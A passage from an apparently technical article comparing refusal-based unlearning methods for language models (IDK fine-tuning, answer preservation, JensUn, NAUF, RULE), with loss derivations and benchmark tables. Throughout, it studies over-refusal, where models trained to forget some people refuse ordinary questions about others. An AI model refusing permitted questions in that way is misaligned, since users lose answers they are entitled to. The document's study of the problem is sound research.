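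The neighbour questions are about subjects linked from the person's Wikipedia page, filtered by popularity and by GPT-4. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, the model should no longer answer who wrote *The Shining* but should still answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues tested such facts with direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. The scores are ROUGE-L recall, out of 100, except for TriviaQA, which uses F1, a different measure of word overlap.

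| Model and training | Forget: questions | Forget: blanks | Neighbours: questions | Neighbours: blanks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 76.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 95.6 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, all weights | 13.4 | 72.7 | 45.6 | 86.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 49.6 | 85.4 | 74.1 | 87.3 | 58.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini, original | 47.4 | 47.1 | 61.4 | 56.2 | 15.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini, all weights | 46.6 | 47.6 | 61.5 | 57.2 | 15.4 |

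Llama-3 lost almost half of its score on neighbour questions after it was trained to forget one person. Suppression methods reduced that score less, with gradient ascent leaving it at 73.6 and NPO at 69.9, but both removed fewer direct answers about the person.

On neighbours, the score fell by 40 points for direct questions but only 9 for fill-in-the-blank prompts. The model still filled in most of the blanks even for the person it was trained to forget. The training examples were all questions, and prompts to complete a sentence are apparently much less likely to trigger the refusal.

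TriviaQA scores rose, which appears to be the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found with the same model. The prompts may explain this, because Jin and colleagues place several solved trivia questions before each test question, which makes the model more likely to give a short answer than a refusal. F1 also penalises unnecessary words, so a terser model can score higher without getting more answers right. Jin and colleagues also trained on refusals about one person, which is much lighter training than the twenty people Yuan and colleagues used.

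Refusals barely spread in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, but the model also forgot almost nothing it was trained to forget. *Unlearning That Lasts* repeated the test on this model with ten people at once and got the same result. The learning rate, carried over from the original benchmark, was a twentieth of the one Liu and colleagues used, which is probably why so little changed.

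Jin and colleagues also report that when they unlearned 10 to 50 people together on Llama-3, rejection tuning had no significant effect on neighbour knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with the 40-point fall after unlearning a single person. Averaging over both formats would hide some of that fall, but even the combined neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 67.4 in the single-person runs.

### A direct count of refusals

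Unlike these three studies, *Unlearning That Lasts* counted refusals on retained questions. It did so for JensUn, a method that trains the model towards the reply "No idea" with a gentler loss than IDK fine-tuning. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the questions were about historical events instead of people.

The dataset, Less Prominent Facts, has 100 questions whose answers the model should forget. They cover five events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain), the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. Another 500 questions cover related events that the model should still remember, such as the Apollo 11 mission and the eruption that buried Pompeii. The answers are specific names, dates and places, which the model is unlikely to guess.

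Training used 400 of the 500 retained questions. The researchers put each of these 400 to the unlearned model in its original wording and in nine paraphrases, which produced 4,000 replies. About 136 replies (3.4%) were refusals, and another 0.8% were degenerate, repeating tokens from a refusal. None contained the exact phrase "No idea".

The refusals were concentrated in a few questions. The model never refused 88.2% of the questions in any wording, and it refused each of the other 47 or so at least once. On average, it gave a refusal or a degenerate reply to three or four of the ten wordings of each of those questions. A test that asks each question once would misjudge many of them, because the model often refuses one wording of a question but not another.

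The rate also varied by subject:

| Retained questions related to | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
| The Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| The Cod Wars | 9.0% |

The average refusal rate is 3.4%, but there is an 18-fold difference between subjects. A user who asked only about North Atlantic fishing disputes would meet refusals far more than 3.4% of the time.

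These rates probably understate how often the model would refuse questions that training didn't cover, because the retain loss had protected its answers to these same 400 questions, which the test only reworded. The 100 held-out questions concern events that training never mentioned, such as Apollo 17 and the eruption of Mount Tambora. For these, the paper reports accuracy instead of refusals. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 56.0% across seven wordings of each question.

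The refusal rate could be higher than that four-point drop suggests. The original model already answered about 40% of these questions wrongly, and refusing those doesn't lower accuracy or count as over-abstention. Some of the refusals in the 3.4% on the training questions may be harmless for the same reason, and the original model might have refused a few of those questions too.

### Why the figures differ so much

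| Study | Model | What it forgets | Protection during training | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 20 people | GD on 20 other people | 20 people absent from training | Replies passing the factual check: 63% to 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | About 47 people | GD on a sample from about 419 people | New questions about those 419 | 61% of original accuracy kept |
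| Jin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 person | None | Subjects linked to that person | ROUGE-L recall: 85.3 to 45.6 |
| *Unlearning That Lasts* | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 questions on 5 events | JensUn's retain loss on 400 related questions | The same 400, in ten wordings | 3.4% refusals |

The results are in different units. Wrong answers lower a retain score just as refusals do, and refusing a question the model never got right doesn't lower it, so a score of 61 doesn't mean that the model refused 39% of the questions. Only the last row is a refusal rate, and the other studies have no comparable figure.

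Scoring can't explain the gap between the first two rows, though. Both studies applied IDK fine-tuning with GD to the same model and drew people from the same dataset, yet in one study the model answered no questions about the people it should have retained, and in the other it kept 61% of its accuracy. If refusals rarely benefited from the lenient treatment of neutral replies, that leniency accounts for only a small part of the gap.

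The choice of retained people seems more important. Liu and colleagues drew retain examples from about 419 people and tested the model on the same people, while Yuan and colleagues used only 20 people and tested on 20 others. The model could satisfy both parts of the second training objective by answering questions about the 20 familiar names and refusing everyone else, and it did so. This shortcut is harder to learn when there are hundreds of names to protect. The two studies don't separate the benefit of training on more people from the benefit of testing on people the model had seen in training.

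How far refusals spread also depends on the amount and type of forgetting. Without any retain loss, the model kept 3% of its accuracy after learning to refuse questions about 47 people, but more than half of its neighbour score after learning to refuse questions about one person. The neighbours in the second case were also often films or books, and questions about a film's cast look less like the refused questions than questions about another person's life do.

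JensUn's low refusal rate reflects both a different loss and an easier test. *Unlearning That Lasts* helps separate the two by including a baseline that uses KL divergence for both the forget and retain terms. For a fixed refusal, the baseline's forget term is equivalent to the ordinary IDK loss. The baseline's accuracy on the held-out questions was 51.3%, compared with 56.0% for JensUn and 60.1% for the original model. It lost roughly twice as much accuracy as JensUn, but far less than in the total collapse on held-out people, even though the test events were also new to the model. Unlike those people, however, each test event was chosen to resemble events that the retain loss had covered.

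## The view that the retain loss must push refusals down

Most of the models that stopped answering had a retain loss throughout training. Yuan and colleagues argue that the usual retain losses protect against the wrong change. Suppression methods lower the probability of stored answers, so it makes sense to counter them with a loss that keeps it high. IDK fine-tuning instead raises the probability of a refusal after any question that resembles the forget set. GD and KL are both meant to preserve the answer, and neither specifically penalizes refusals. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a retain loss that keeps the answer likely and makes a refusal to the same question unlikely.

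### Do GD and KL leave refusals unpenalised?

Taken literally, that claim is too strong. The probabilities of all next tokens sum to one, so a refusal's first token can gain probability only if other tokens lose it. At the first token of a retained answer, GD pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so it substantially pushes down a refusal token that has reached a probability of 0.55 there.

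KL also penalises refusals, and the version that Yuan and colleagues use does so heavily. Suppose the probability of the answer's first token has fallen from 0.99 to 0.45 and that of the refusal's has risen from 0.001 to 0.55. The KL divergence from the new model to the original is then about 3.1, compared with about 0.8 in the direction that Maini and colleagues use. Evidently neither penalty is enough, since DPO+KL still had zero utility on TOFU's 5% and 10% tasks, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, which measures KL in the other direction, reports utilities of 0.00 and 0.08 for IDK+KL on the same tasks.

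One likely reason is that the retain loss pushes refusals down strongly only after they have already become likely. GD's push against a refusal's first token is only as large as that token's probability, which is perhaps 0.001 at the start.

Averaging further weakens the retain loss's push against refusals. Both retain losses average over the tokens of the answer, so the first token, which decides between answering and refusing, has a weight of one thirtieth in a 30-token answer. In a six-token refusal its weight is one sixth, so it counts five times as much in the forget term as in the retain term. Even when the refusal has just become more likely than the answer, the GD loss for the whole answer can be as low as 0.03, because the later tokens stay close to certain.

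GD and KL also check the model's predictions only along the stored answer, given the correct earlier tokens. Neither loss measures what the model writes after it has begun a refusal with "I'm". *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, addresses this by having the model write its own replies to retained questions. A frozen copy of the model, prompted with the correct answer, supplies the target probabilities at each step, so a refusal affects the loss as soon as the model produces one. The method also draws more retain examples than forget examples to keep the model from learning to refuse questions in general.

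Finally, a retain loss acts directly only on the examples that the training program draws. The loss that Yuan and colleagues propose has the same limit, so if it does better with the same retain set, thin coverage can't fully explain the collapse.

### The answer preservation loss

Yuan and colleagues call their retain loss answer preservation (AP). For each retained question q with stored answer a, the training program draws a random refusal target r and computes

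L(AP) = −(1/β) · average of log σ( −β · log[p(r|q) / p(a|q)] )

As before, σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. The loss is close in form to DPO with the roles exchanged, so the answer is the preferred reply and the refusal is the rejected one. Unlike DPO, this loss needs no frozen copy of the original model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also describes the method as similar in spirit to DPO.

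The gradient shows how the loss works. Write M for log[p(r|q) / p(a|q)], which is negative when the answer is likelier than the refusal. Because −log σ(−βM) equals log(1 + e^(βM)), the loss for one question is (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βM)). Its derivative with respect to M is

W = e^(βM) / (1 + e^(βM)) = 1 / (1 + [p(a|q) / p(r|q)]^β)

and the chain rule then gives

∇L(AP) = average of W · ( ∇log p(r|q) − ∇log p(a|q) )

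Training moves the weights against this gradient. The first term lowers the probability of the refusal, as gradient ascent would, and the second raises the probability of the answer, as GD would. W scales both terms and grows as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the answer.

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. The table compares this with β = 1.

| p(answer) / p(refusal) | W with β = 0.1 | W with β = 1 |
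|---|---|---|
| e^20 (about 485 million) | 0.12 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| e^−20 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Yuan and colleagues describe W as far below 1 early in training, when the answer is much likelier than the refusal. That would be true with β = 1, and the loss would do almost nothing until the refusal was nearly as likely as the answer. With β = 0.1, W is 0.12 when the answer is 485 million times likelier, and it would fall to 0.01 only at a ratio of about e^46. W does adapt, but only by a factor of about seven across the table.

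If the answer and the refusal begin with different tokens, AP pushes the refusal's first token down by W and the answer's first token up by W, and leaves the scores of all other tokens alone. At the start, the push against the refusal is about 0.12, compared with 0.001 for GD before averaging. As Yuan and colleagues write it, AP also uses the probability of the whole reply without dividing by its length, so a long answer doesn't dilute the push on its first token. AP therefore corrects both the late start and the dilution. Yuan and colleagues did not test GD with a larger weight, so it is hard to say how much of AP's success comes from penalizing the refusal explicitly and how much from pushing harder.

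### Results on invented authors

IDK+AP keeps the ordinary IDK loss on the forget set but replaces GD with AP on the retain set. On TOFU, Yuan and colleagues found almost the same utility on all three tasks, whereas IDK+GD's utility had fallen to zero on the 5% task. The model still refused what it should, with a ROUGE-L of 0.04 or less on the forget set.

| Score for IDK+AP | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
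|---|---|---|---|
| Model utility | 0.758 | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Retain set: ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Retain set: replies passing the factual check | 92% | 65% | 63% |
| Retain set: similarity to earlier replies | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Real Authors: ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| World Facts: ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Between the 1% and 10% tasks, the share of retain-set replies that passed the factual check fell by 29 percentage points, while utility fell by only 0.01. Utility is a harmonic mean, so it depends most on its lowest numbers, and some of those improved. For example, the probability score on Real Authors rose from 0.49 to 0.57.

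Most of the failed replies were probably not refusals. The similarity score compares the meaning of each reply with the model's reply to the same question before unlearning. When IDK+GD made the model refuse nearly everything on the 5% task, this score averaged 0.05. An average of 0.89 therefore means that at most about 12% of replies were refusals, even if every other reply stayed the same. At least two-thirds of the failures on the 10% task must then be answers with wrong or added details. AP seems to have largely stopped the refusals from spreading, but it did not keep the retained facts intact.

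The result has held up in a second set of runs. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports utilities of 0.757, 0.752 and 0.742 for IDK+AP on the three tasks.

Replacing GD with AP also preserves utility under DPO, but it lowers forget efficacy more than it does for IDK fine-tuning. On the 5% task, the change raised DPO's utility from zero to 0.72 and lowered its forget efficacy from 0.82 to 0.55. For IDK fine-tuning, forget efficacy fell only from 0.80 to 0.75. DPO's push toward refusal weakens as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the answer, which may make it less able to counteract AP on similar questions. The IDK loss keeps pushing until the refusal is certain.

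On the 5% task with LoRA, IDK+AP reached a utility of 0.75 and a forget efficacy of 0.74. IDK+GD had the same utility but barely forgot anything.

### Results on real people

In a harder test with 20 real people to forget, every baseline refusal method had zero utility on people absent from training. The retain loss again covered only 20 other people.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | IDK+GD | IDK+AP | IDK+AP with LoRA |
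|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on held-out people | 0.615 | 0.000 | 0.531 | 0.535 |
| TriviaQA | 0.511 | 0.248 | 0.336 | 0.471 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.361 | 0.324 | 0.271 | 0.362 |

The first row is the best evidence for this view. Training on 20 names protected answers about 20 others, which GD on the same number of people failed to do. This is plausibly because the refusals are the same for everyone. Making "I'm not sure" less likely after a question about one director should also make it less likely after a question about another, whereas raising the probability of one director's birthplace doesn't help with questions about anyone else.

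The protection was incomplete, as the number of replies about held-out people that passed the factual check fell from 251 of 400 before unlearning to 175 after IDK+AP. The similarity score was 0.80, which by the same reasoning as on TOFU is consistent with refusals in up to about a fifth of replies. But some of the decline probably comes from fine-tuning itself, because the LoRA control model, which never trained on refusals, had a utility of 0.482, lower than IDK+AP with LoRA.

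*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports nearly the same utility for this experiment, 0.528, but its general benchmark scores are identical to those of Yuan and colleagues, so it is safer not to count this result as an independent replication.

AP helped less on questions less like those in the retain set. It recovered only about a third of what IDK+GD had lost on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test in which the wrong options are common misconceptions, it did worse than the other refusal methods. LoRA removed most of the first problem and all of the second with hardly any change in forgetting, so neither seems inherent in the AP loss. The damage may come from how far full fine-tuning moves the weights. A developer using AP on a real model would have good reason to start with LoRA.

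### Repeated requests

Yuan and colleagues ran successive TOFU requests at all three sizes, with ten rounds of 1%, ten of 5% and nine of 10%. Each round started from the model the previous round produced. The retain set was whatever data remained, so it shrank with each round.

IDK+AP kept its utility through all ten rounds when each round covered 1% of the authors. In the two longer sequences, utility declined over the last few rounds and was close to zero after refusal training on 90% of the authors. The losses were on Real Authors and World Facts, while ROUGE-L and the factual check stayed stable on the retain set of invented authors.

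Yuan and colleagues suspect that the weight W is responsible. With fewer retained questions, the model can more easily make each stored answer far more likely than a refusal, which shrinks W and so weakens the pressure against refusals in general. This is possible, but with β = 0.1 the ratio would have to grow from e^20 to about e^27.5 just to halve W.

A simpler explanation is that the retain set became too narrow. In the ninth round it held 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and by then the model had learned to refuse 3,600 questions about 180 others. Nothing in training showed the model that it should still answer questions about Paris or Shakespeare.

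To counter the decline, Yuan and colleagues topped up the retain set with random examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset unrelated to TOFU. From the sixth round on, they added enough to keep the total at 2,000. By the ninth round, the set contained 1,600 Alpaca examples and 400 about authors. This largely prevented the fall in utility, but because the added examples made the retain set both larger and more varied, the cause of the decline remains unclear. Adding examples about more invented authors instead would separate the two explanations. That should help about as much as Alpaca did if W is the problem, and much less if narrowness is.

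Another approach restricts the updates instead of changing the losses. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, store a compact summary of each layer's inputs on earlier forget sets. In later rounds, they remove the part of each update that would change the layer's response to those inputs. They argue that repeated requests otherwise keep pushing the model along directions that earlier requests have already damaged. On TOFU and RWKU, they found that this projection kept standard unlearning objectives from collapsing over successive requests and did not weaken forgetting. It works with any loss trained by gradient steps, so a developer could add it to IDK fine-tuning. It doesn't address refusals that spread within the first request, because there are no earlier inputs to protect.

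### A gentler push towards the refusal

JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, has a retain loss that never mentions refusals, and still produced them in only a few percent of replies to retained questions. Instead of adding a stronger counterweight, it weakens the early push towards the refusal. Both of its losses use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q through their average M:

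JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. On the forget set, JensUn compares the model's probabilities for each token with a target that puts all the probability on the next token of the refusal. The training program repeats the refusal, "No idea", until it is as long as the original answer. On the retain set, JensUn compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model.

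The case for this choice rests on a result about gradients. Let s be the probability that the model gives to the refusal token at some position. The total size of the forget gradient, added up over the scores of all possible tokens, is

- 2(1 − s) for the KL divergence, which here equals the ordinary IDK loss;
- s(1 − s) · log[(1 + s)/s] for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Probability of the refusal token | KL gradient | Jensen-Shannon gradient |
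|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

At the start, when the refusal is very unlikely, the KL gradient is almost 300 times larger than the Jensen-Shannon gradient. The retain gradient starts at zero with either divergence. With KL, the first updates therefore push towards refusal at nearly full strength, and they affect similar questions before the retain loss can counteract this. With Jensen-Shannon, the push starts small and grows as the refusal becomes likelier, and by then the retain gradient is no longer zero.

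The absolute sizes in the table matter less than they appear to. These experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a smaller gradient doesn't necessarily mean a smaller step. The balance between the two losses should still matter, and *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that the two gradients stayed similar in size throughout JensUn training. But *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), which develops the method further, adjusts the two losses during training because their gradients differ in scale.

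The comparison with KL on both sets supports the argument. A language model compared each unlearned model's replies to general instructions with the original model's, and a score of 0.5 meant they were equally good. JensUn scored 0.48 and the KL version 0.36. In the KL run, reply quality dropped early and never recovered, as expected from the gradient analysis.

The gap was wider when training used only the original wording of each question, for 60 epochs. Accuracy on the 400 retained training questions, averaged over ten wordings, was 52.6% before unlearning, 49.2% after JensUn and 22.1% after the KL version. Both methods removed nearly all the targeted answers. Cutting the KL version's learning rate to a third raised its retained accuracy to 48.1%, but the model still answered 66% of the forget questions in at least one wording.

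Even JensUn disturbs retained answers at first. Its retain loss rose over the first 50 updates while accuracy on the retain set fell, and accuracy did not fully recover until about update 175. Stopping at 100 updates, when the model no longer answered any forget questions, would have left retain accuracy below its starting level.

JensUn did less well at preserving neighbouring facts when *Unlearning That Lasts* used it to make Phi-3 Mini forget ten famous people from RWKU, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues. Accuracy on those facts fell from about 60% to 41% for fill-in-the-blank prompts and 42% for direct questions. The run trained on paragraphs instead of questions, and the retain loss covered text about ten other people, so the retain examples differed from the test in both subject and format. The paper doesn't report how many of the lost answers became refusals.

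## The view that examples must teach which names are covered

Answer preservation penalizes needless refusals more heavily during training, but it doesn't change the training examples. Liu and colleagues hold that the examples themselves cause the spread, because a bare "I don't know" is the same reply no matter who the question is about.

Suppose the forget set holds questions about Dario Argento and 19 other people. A model could fit every example by refusing questions about those 20 people or by refusing short questions about anyone's life. Refusing all such questions is the simpler rule, and the model can learn a few retained names as exceptions, as seems to have happened in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. On this view, the remedy is to train on questions that differ only in the name, so that nothing else predicts whether to answer or refuse.

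### Refusals that name the person

Liu and colleagues built their Name-Aware Unlearning Framework (NAUF) on this idea. NAUF makes two changes to IDK fine-tuning, and the first is to include the person's name in the refusal targets. GPT-4 wrote 100 templates with a slot for the name, which produce replies such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about Darrell Hammond."

It isn't obvious why this should help. A model writes from left to right, and all 100 templates begin with an apology or a phrase such as "I'm unable", so the model has started to refuse before it writes the name. It can also copy the name from the question as easily for a retained person as for a forgotten one. Perhaps the training makes the model attend more closely to the name, but it would still need to learn which names call for a refusal.

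The second change, which Liu and colleagues call contrastive data augmentation, supplies some of that contrast. For each person in the forget set, the program takes questions about other people and replaces their names with that person's name. "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" becomes "What is Darrell Hammond's nationality?", and the target reply is a refusal that names Hammond.

The program does the same for people in the retain set, but for them the training target is whatever the original model answers. A question about whether the film producer Ceán Chaffin had won an award from the American Film Institute became one about the musician Brian Eno. The original model replied that Eno had not won one, so that became the training answer. The method doesn't check these answers, so it keeps the model's behaviour on retained people the same, including any mistakes.

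The swapped questions come from both sets of people, so similar questions appear with refusals for some names and answers for others. Adding the swapped questions doubles the training data.

### What naming and swapping each contribute

Liu and colleagues tested NAUF on the same RETURN split used to test bare refusals, with about 47 people to forget and 419 to retain. The scores are again the percentages of accuracy lost on the people to forget and kept on the people to retain.

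| Retain loss | Refusals | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I don't know" | 96.5 | 3.2 |
| None | Named | 99.8 | 0.3 |
| None | Named, with swapped questions | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| GD | "I don't know" | 89.7 | 60.6 |
| GD | Named | 70.7 | 75.7 |
| GD | Named, with swapped questions | 81.1 | 76.3 |
| KL | "I don't know" | 96.2 | 52.0 |
| KL | Named | 94.4 | 63.8 |
| KL | Named, with swapped questions | 93.7 | 67.8 |

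Without a retain loss, named refusals spread to everyone, just as bare ones did. Naming the person in the reply evidently can't limit the refusals unless the model also trains on people it should answer questions about. The retain score of 0.1 shows that the lenient scoring rarely accepted named refusals as correct.

With the KL retain loss, naming the person lowered the forget score by only 2 points and raised the retain score by 12. Swapped questions added another 4 points. With GD, naming raised the retain score by 15 points but lowered the forget score by 19. Much of that gain may therefore reflect fewer refusals overall. Swapped questions then brought the forget score back up by 10 points.

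Even in the best combined result, 93.7 and 67.8, the model lost about a third of its accuracy on people it should have remembered.

The named refusals also differ from the bare ones in ways unrelated to names. TOFU's refusals mostly start with "I", whereas the named templates are split almost evenly among five openings: "Sorry", "Apologies", "Regrettably", "Unfortunately" and phrases that start with "I". Suppose the first token of a retained answer has a probability of 0.45. The model would refuse if one refusal opening had the remaining 0.55, but if five openings shared it, the most likely one would have only about 0.12, and the model would give the answer.

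Named refusals are also longer, so the crucial first token counts for less in a loss that averages over tokens. Both differences would make refusals rarer for everyone, which fits the GD results but fits the KL results less well, because forgetting hardly changed there. A run with equally long and varied refusals that left out the name would show how much the name itself contributes.

The benefit of the swapped questions is also uncertain, because some of the 4-point gain could come from extra training. Doubling the data doubles the number of updates in five epochs, and Liu and colleagues found that longer training with KL gradually raised NAUF's retain score anyway.

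NAUF's advantage also depended on the size of the forget set. The next table compares NAUF with bare refusals, both using the KL retain loss.

| People to forget (approx.) | Bare: forget score | Bare: retain score | NAUF: forget score | NAUF: retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97 | 23 | 93 | 28 |
| 23 | 87 | 26 | 95 | 68 |
| 47 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 68 |
| 93 | 43 | 75 | 94 | 71 |

The improvement is largest with 23 people to forget, where NAUF retained far more and also forgot more. With 93 people, bare refusals had a slightly higher retain score but much weaker forgetting. With five people, the case closest to a typical privacy request, NAUF lost over 70% of retained accuracy. That run had at most about twenty updates, which may be too few to learn which names are covered.

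### From swapped names to reinforcement learning

NAUF picks its swapped questions at random, so a question about a forgotten person doesn't necessarily have a twin about a retained one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, pair them deliberately. They also replace much of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RULE, short for Reinforcement Unlearning, has three steps:

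1. A short round of fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse questions about the target. The refusals are TOFU's wordings with the name added, such as "I'm not certain about Stephen King." This stage uses no retained questions.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each forget question to be about another well-known person, keeping its style, structure and length. A question about Stephen King might become one about J.K. Rowling. These are the boundary examples, which the model should answer.
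3. The model writes several replies to each forget question and each boundary example. A program scores them, and the training raises or lowers their probability according to the scores.

The first step, fine-tuning, is needed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model already produces. Before unlearning, the model almost never refuses a question about King, so there would be almost no refusals to reward. In a run that skipped fine-tuning, the model scored 71.4 on forget questions, close to its original 76.9.

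The first step also causes over-abstention. Zhang, Jin and colleagues write that the refusal-trained model often declines similar questions that it should answer. The boundary examples are meant to correct this.

### How the reward works

The scoring program checks two things about each reply, and each is worth half a point. For a forget question, the reward is

r = 0.5 · [the reply matches a refusal pattern] + 0.5 · [the reply names the target]

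and for a boundary example it is

r = 0.5 · [the reply matches no refusal pattern] + 0.5 · [ROUGE-L against the reference exceeds a threshold]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The reference is the original model's reply to the same boundary example. The table applies these rules to questions about the two authors' debut novels.

| Question about | Reply | First part | Second part | Reward |
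|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | "I'm not familiar with Stephen King." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| King | "I'm not sure about that." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| King | "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*." | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| King | "*Carrie*." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rowling | The correct title, in words close to the reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rowling | An answer with little overlap with the reference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
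| Rowling | "I'm not familiar with J.K. Rowling." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct refusal and a good answer both score the full point, and a needless refusal scores nothing. Oddly, on the forget side, an answer that reveals the title and names King scores the same as a refusal that leaves out the name. Training can still favour a refusal that names King, which scores higher than either, but only if the model sometimes produces one.

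The scores matter only in comparison with other replies to the same question. In the main version of RULE, the training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the average reward of the group from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight replies to the Rowling question. Six are needless refusals with a reward of 0, and two are good answers with a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each good answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each refusal about −0.58. Training makes the answers more likely and the refusals less likely. If all eight replies were refusals, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this question. The first step therefore has to be light enough that the model still answers some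 boundary examples.

Unlike GD and KL, RULE scores replies the model itself writes, so training makes a needless refusal less likely from its first token onwards. RULE combines this direct penalty on refusals, which Yuan and colleagues favour, with examples that isolate the name, so its success could support either view.

During reinforcement learning, a further term penalises divergence from the refusal-trained model of the first step, rather than from the original. This helps keep the refusals, but it also pulls the model towards a version that refuses too much.

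The refusal patterns are a list of phrases, which can misclassify replies. The list includes "didn't have", so a correct answer containing those words would count as a refusal and lose half a point. "I can't discuss J.K. Rowling" matches none of the phrases, so that needless refusal would score 0.5. Such errors seem uncommon, since Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that the list agreed with human judgement in over 95% of the replies they sampled.

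### Deeper forgetting, but no recovery among neighbours

The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues. All scores are ROUGE-L out of 100. Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, normalises rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group.

| Model | Target: questions | Target: blanks | Target: adversarial prompts | Target: all | Neighbours: questions | Neighbours: blanks | Neighbours: all |
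|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3 | 85.6 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 93.1 | 87.6 |
| Refusal stage only | 43.0 | 77.1 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 71.6 | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 16.8 | 28.0 | 38.3 | 27.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 12.6 | 20.2 | 35.0 | 22.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 64.2 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 40.6 | 52.5 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 72.1 | 83.2 | 77.6 |

The refusal stage lowered the neighbour score by about 10 points. The boundary training didn't recover any of that, and with GRPO the score fell by almost another 4 points. However, the second stage produced much deeper forgetting, and the neighbour score fell by only about an eighth of a point for each point of forgetting with GRPO, compared with about half a point in the refusal stage.

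Most of the change came from fill-in-the-blank prompts. After the refusal stage, the model could still complete most sentences about the target, and GRPO cut its score on these prompts from 77.1 to 28.0. The neighbour score fell by 7 points on fill-in-the-blank prompts and hardly changed on direct questions.

The loss on neighbours grows again when the model forgets more about the target. Reinforce++ removed about 5 more points of knowledge about the target than GRPO did, but it also lost over 9 more points on neighbours.

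RULE looks better when compared with plain refusal training that lowers the target score about as much. When Jin and colleagues trained all the weights of the same model to refuse, its score on direct questions fell to 13.4 for the target and almost halved for neighbours. RULE with GRPO scored 16.8 on the target, but its score on neighbours fell only from 82.0 to 71.3. The two studies may have averaged over different people, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

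The boundary examples may also be the wrong kind for this test. Examples that replace King with Rowling teach the model to keep discussing other authors, but RWKU's neighbour questions, such as those about the cast of *The Shining*, need not resemble questions about an author's life. It would be more direct to test whether the model had learned which name is covered by asking it the same kinds of questions about authors who never appeared in training.

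On RWKU's general factual questions, RULE with GRPO scored 54.8, slightly above the original model's 53.7, so the refusals show no sign of spreading that far. A second set of runs on Llama-3.1 gave 33.9 for the target and 68.9 for neighbours. Those figures are hard to interpret because the original model and the baselines have exactly the same scores in the Llama-3.1 and Llama-3 tables.

### Training without the boundary examples

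Zhang, Jin and colleagues also ran RULE without its boundary examples. The neighbour score fell to 23.6, from 73.7 with the full method, and they conclude that the examples keep the model from refusing every question.

However, this run replaced the name-swapped questions with questions from another famous person's forget set. The result therefore can't show what would happen if the model trained on the original target's forget questions alone.

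The paper is also unclear about what training rewarded for the substituted questions. It calls them "unrelated rejection targets" in one place but says elsewhere that the model was supposed to retain the other person's information. If training rewarded refusals to both the forget questions and the substituted ones, the model had no examples of questions to answer, so a collapse would be expected. If it rewarded answers to the substituted questions, the result would be much stronger evidence that boundary examples must closely match the forget questions.

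Another reason for caution is that the low neighbour score may come partly from broken text. A language model rated the replies to forget questions for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness, and the average fell to 25.4 out of 100. The model from the refusal stage scored 73.4, and gradient ascent, which often produces gibberish, scored 40.7. A model that refused everything in fluent sentences should at least score well on readability.

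A cleaner test comes from a method for models that handle both images and text. In *ASRU*, Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the boundary examples without replacing them. They first taught the model a benchmark of fictional people with portraits and written profiles.

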